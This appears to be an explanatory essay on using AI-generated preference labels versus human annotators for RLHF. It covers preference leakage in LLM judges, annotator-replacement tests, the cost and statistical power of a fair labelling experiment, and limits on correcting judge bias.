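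This reliance on human data may matter less over time. Lambert considers it outdated to worry that models will inevitably get worse by learning from each other's output, though one of the safeguards he lists is mixing in human data. New human labels can also help an AI labeller. When Liu and colleagues added human-checked pairs similar to the one being labelled to the prompt, the resulting reward model scored 0.9 points higher than one trained with plain AI labelling.

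These differences don't all shift the results in the same direction, so no simple correction would turn the published ties into an estimate for a frontier lab.

### When the judge is related to the labeller

Some comparisons also rely on an LLM judge to decide which trained model is better. If the judge is the AI labeller or a closely related model, it may favour the style that the AI labels rewarded.

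Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this kind of bias. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a copy of a small model on each set of answers. They then compared these "student" models in pairs on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks, with the large models as judges.

For each pair of students, they calculated a leakage score:

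leakage = average over the two students of (A − M) / M

Here A is the student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and M is the average of its win rates under the two teachers. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o is the judge, but only 40% of the time when Gemini is. Then A is 60% and M is 50%, so A is a fifth higher than M. Gemini's student also wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other, so the leakage score is 20%. With unbiased judges of equal skill, the score should be about zero.

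| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the bias is symmetrical, a score of 23.6% means each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins and the other judge gives that student about 38%, so the choice of judge would decide which student wins.

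The last row offers only limited reassurance, because the score only detects disagreement between two judges. If GPT-4o and Llama both score the same style too highly, they could overrate the same student and the score would still be zero.

The students in the table all learned by imitating their teachers' answers, but preference labels don't work that way. Li and colleagues also ran a version much closer to RLAIF. They first trained Mistral on human-written examples and sampled two answers from it for each prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini each chose the better answer, and the researchers trained on those choices with DPO. The leakage score fell to 5.2%.

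That is a big drop, and with only 500 questions in one benchmark and 805 in the other, some of the remaining 5.2% could be chance. But if it's real, each judge adds about 2.6 points to the win rate of the model trained on its own labels. Researchers comparing human and AI labels are often looking for a difference of about that size. In Google's experiment, for instance, AI labels beat human labels 52% to 48% on helpful chat. Google's result doesn't have this problem because it used human judges, but the instruction-following scores in Ivison and colleagues' comparison do, since they rely partly on an LLM judge.

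Using a different model from the same developer as the judge only partly reduces leakage. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged student models trained to imitate GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the leakage score was 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it was 2.8%, though older models may also be worse at judging.

The bias appears to depend heavily on style. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked to, but a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style without changing their meaning, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini's students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so roughly half the measured bias had little to do with content.

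Asking GPT-4 to judge fairly did not reduce its bias towards related models. Li and colleagues tested it on comparisons that people had already judged, and measured how much more often its mistakes favoured related models than unrelated ones. The gap was 17.8 points with an ordinary prompt and 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate calibration set cut the gap to 7.3. The researchers needed human judgments to find out whether any of these methods worked.

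### When can a model replace an annotator?

An agreement rate doesn't settle whether a model is good enough, because the people it agrees with also make mistakes. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a stricter standard. A researcher needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 labelled items, then follows these steps:

1. Set one annotator aside.
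2. For each item, check whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining people.
3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model.
4. Subtract an allowance from the annotator's figure, because the model is cheaper, and test whether the model's figure is significantly higher.
5. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

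Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled workers and 10 for crowdworkers. Suppose that, out of 100 items, the model agrees better with the other annotators on 15, the annotator being tested agrees better with them on 20, and the two tie on 65. The model then does at least as well as the annotator on 80% of items, and she does at least as well as the model on 85%. If she is an expert, the allowance reduces her figure to 65%, and the model's lead is statistically significant. With the crowdworker allowance, her figure is 75%, and the model's lead could easily be chance.

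So the same performance can be good enough to replace an expert but not a crowdworker. This makes sense if the aim is to save money, since experts cost more. It makes much less sense for a lab that hired experts because mistakes would have serious consequences. Calderon and colleagues do say that researchers can choose another allowance if they justify it, and they give the consequences of mistakes as a reason to do so.

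The test was applied to six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompting method, but none passed on the full data from MT-Bench, the dataset most like ordinary preference labelling. On that benchmark, GPT-4 had agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. Either those agreement rates made GPT-4 look better than it was, or the test had too little data. The second explanation is plausible, because only two people on average had labelled each comparison, so setting one aside often left a single person to compare with.

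*AltRA-Test*, which the same three researchers wrote with three others, makes better use of such data. The software repeatedly samples three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether the group's agreement falls by more than a small allowance. By default, disagreement may rise by 10%, so on MultiPref, where human agreement is 0.28, agreement could fall to about 0.21 before exceeding that allowance.

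The researchers tested 18 models, from small open ones to recent commercial ones, on up to 20 datasets each. The models passed in 35% of cases with the standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of its 20 datasets. One image dataset had known correct answers, which let the researchers check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people there, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

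Both tests compare a model with whoever supplied the human labels, so a model's pass against website visitors is no evidence of how it compares with doctors. A pass can also hide disagreement within the group of annotators. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators. When the researchers required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only one model did, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. Neither test can detect mistakes that people and the model share.

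A frontier lab could easily run *AltRA-Test* on its own annotators. At about $8 for a three-minute expert label, three labels on each of 100 comparisons would cost around $2,500. The lab could publish the result without releasing its data. This would be the first public evidence on a frontier lab's own labels, though it wouldn't show which labels train a better model, since Google found that agreement predicts this poorly.

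Readers would also need to know who the annotators were. *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Wei et al., 2025) provides a checklist for studies that compare AI with people. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists it among many reporting standards.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a related standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. They should also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human and AI tests. If there was no human comparison, they should explain why. For preference labels, it would also help to know the time allowed per comparison, the method of payment and the full instructions. Very few published comparisons of human and AI labels report all of this,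 and those that reuse an old dataset often can't.

### What a fair experiment would look like

A research team could start with one model, 10,000 new prompts and two of the model's own answers to each. Ten thousand pairs is about the size of HelpSteer2, which was enough to train a good reward model. Several groups would then label the same pairs:

| Labeller | Assumed price per label | Cost of 10,000 labels |
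|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers with brief instructions | $1 | $10,000 |
| Trained annotators, three minutes per pair | $2.33 | $23,000 |
| Professionals in the relevant field, 20 minutes per pair | $55.50 | $555,000 |
| A current AI model | Under $0.01 | Under $100 |

The trained annotators, the professionals and the AI labeller should get the same instructions. The researchers should test these instructions on a few hundred pairs and revise them for both the people and the model. The crowdworkers should get only brief instructions, to show what is lost by using cheap labels.

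The team would then train a separate model on each set of labels, using the same code. After the first round, each model needs labels on its own answers to stay on-policy. The four models will write different answers, so only the prompts can stay the same in later rounds. The team should therefore report the first round separately, as the cleanest comparison of labels, and treat later rounds as a comparison of whole pipelines.

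For the final evaluation, experts who hadn't supplied any of the training labels would compare the trained models' answers without knowing which labels each model was trained on. If the professionals who supplied labels also judged the answers, the model trained on their labels could win by matching their tastes. Li and colleagues found the same circularity with AI.

The number of judgments depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. To tell a true win rate of 52% from 50%, it needs:

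n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48))² / (0.52 − 0.50)² ≈ 4,900

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (its statistical power). With only 1,000 judgments, the team would miss a true rate of 52% about three times in four. Detecting a rate of 51% would take nearly 20,000 judgments.

Those judgments have to be independent, so the team should use 4,900 different prompts, with one expert for each. Three experts judging the same pair will tend to agree, so the second and third judgments add less information than judgments on new pairs would.

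At Mercor's average rate plus a vendor's margin, 4,900 expert judgments would cost:

| Time per judgment | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | $41,000 |
| 20 minutes | $272,000 |
| 1 hour | $816,000 |

Comparing the AI-trained model with each of the three human-trained ones takes 14,700 judgments, which would cost about $816,000 at 20 minutes each. With $588,000 for the training labels, the experiment comes to about $1.4 million before salaries and computing. Few universities could pay that, but a frontier lab could. The total is small compared with the $10 million to $20 million that Lambert thinks Meta spent on preference data for Llama 3.1.

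Experts' mistakes could raise the cost because they pull the measured win rate towards 50%. If each expert is right about 82% of the time, roughly what the agreement rate in GDPval implies, a true win rate of 52% will be measured as about 51.3%. Detecting that smaller lead over 50% would take about 12,000 judgments instead of 4,900.

Training is also partly random, so two models trained on the same labels can turn out differently. Even a million judgments on one pair of models would show that those two models differ, but not whether the labels caused the difference. If chance typically shifts the win rate by two points from one pair of training runs to the next, the team would need at least eight pairs to detect a two-point effect reliably. It could divide the expert judgments among the pairs, so the extra cost would mostly be for computing.

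An LLM judge could reduce the bill, but probably not by much. The usual method is to have the judge assess a very large number of answers and use a smaller set of human judgments to correct its bias. If AI judgments are practically free, the number of human judgments falls to:

n × (1 − c²)

Here c is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. When each side wins about half the time, c is twice the agreement rate minus one. The automated grader in GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, so c is 0.32, and the number of human judgments needed would fall from 4,900 to about 4,400. With 85% agreement, it would fall to about 2,500. But judges reach agreement that high mostly on easy comparisons, and two versions of the same model with slightly different training won't be easy to tell apart.

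Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a related limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024). If each answer is either right or wrong, and the judge is no more accurate than the model it is grading, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. If all the judge's mistakes are rejections of correct answers, c² is about 0.44, and the team needs about 560 human labels instead of 1,000. If the mistakes are split evenly between rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones, c² is about 0.20, and the team needs about 800.

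The bound concerns correct answers, not preferences, and it doesn't apply if the judge is clearly more accurate than the model it grades. A university testing a small model can therefore save more by using a much stronger judge, but a lab testing the best model in the world has no stronger judge to use.

### Other findings that rest on the same data

Researchers also use public preference datasets to compare training methods, and those results may not carry over to a lab's data either. UltraFeedback's lead over Anthropic's labels grew when Ivison and colleagues switched from DPO to PPO, so the benefit of switching depended on the data. A lab with better labels, or with labels on its own model's answers, might rank the two methods differently.

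The public evidence is also less varied than it looks. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. Among those built on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the original did best on average across the newer benchmarks, ahead of every version with a modified loss function. They caution that this result covers only one family of models, but it suggests that some apparent advances in method were adjustments to one dataset and one benchmark.

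Poor data can even reverse a conclusion. Liu and colleagues added 12 million unfiltered public pairs to their training data, and the resulting reward model did no better than the one they started with. When they filtered the pairs first, its scores kept rising as they added more. A team with only the unfiltered pairs could reasonably have concluded that more preference data doesn't help.

Criticisms of RLHF that rely on public data have a similar weakness. Ghafouri and colleagues' main figures on inconsistency come from 100 people who rated harmful prompts on a scale, and participants in PRISM, their other dataset, were deliberately given no instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people's choices are a reasonable guide to their preferences when they understand the question the same way, have settled views and use an interface that records those views properly. Labs pay for training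 and instructions partly so that raters understand the question the same way.

That's no reason to assume the labs succeed. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checks that a lab could add cheaply, such as showing annotators the same pair weeks apart, rewording it, or reversing the order of the answers. Public datasets rarely include such repeats, but a lab could plan them from the start.

Some objections to RLHF don't depend on the quality of the dataset. In his lecture on preferences, Lambert traces the idea of a single reward score to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It proves that one number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions, including consistency with each other. Lambert argues that preferences about AI answers meet almost none of these conditions, because they change over time and with how someone asks the question.

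He also cites Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting rule can combine people's rankings into one collective ranking while meeting a few basic standards of fairness. Hiring better annotators doesn't solve this problem, because two careful doctors can want different things from the same answer, and the reward model still has to give it one score.
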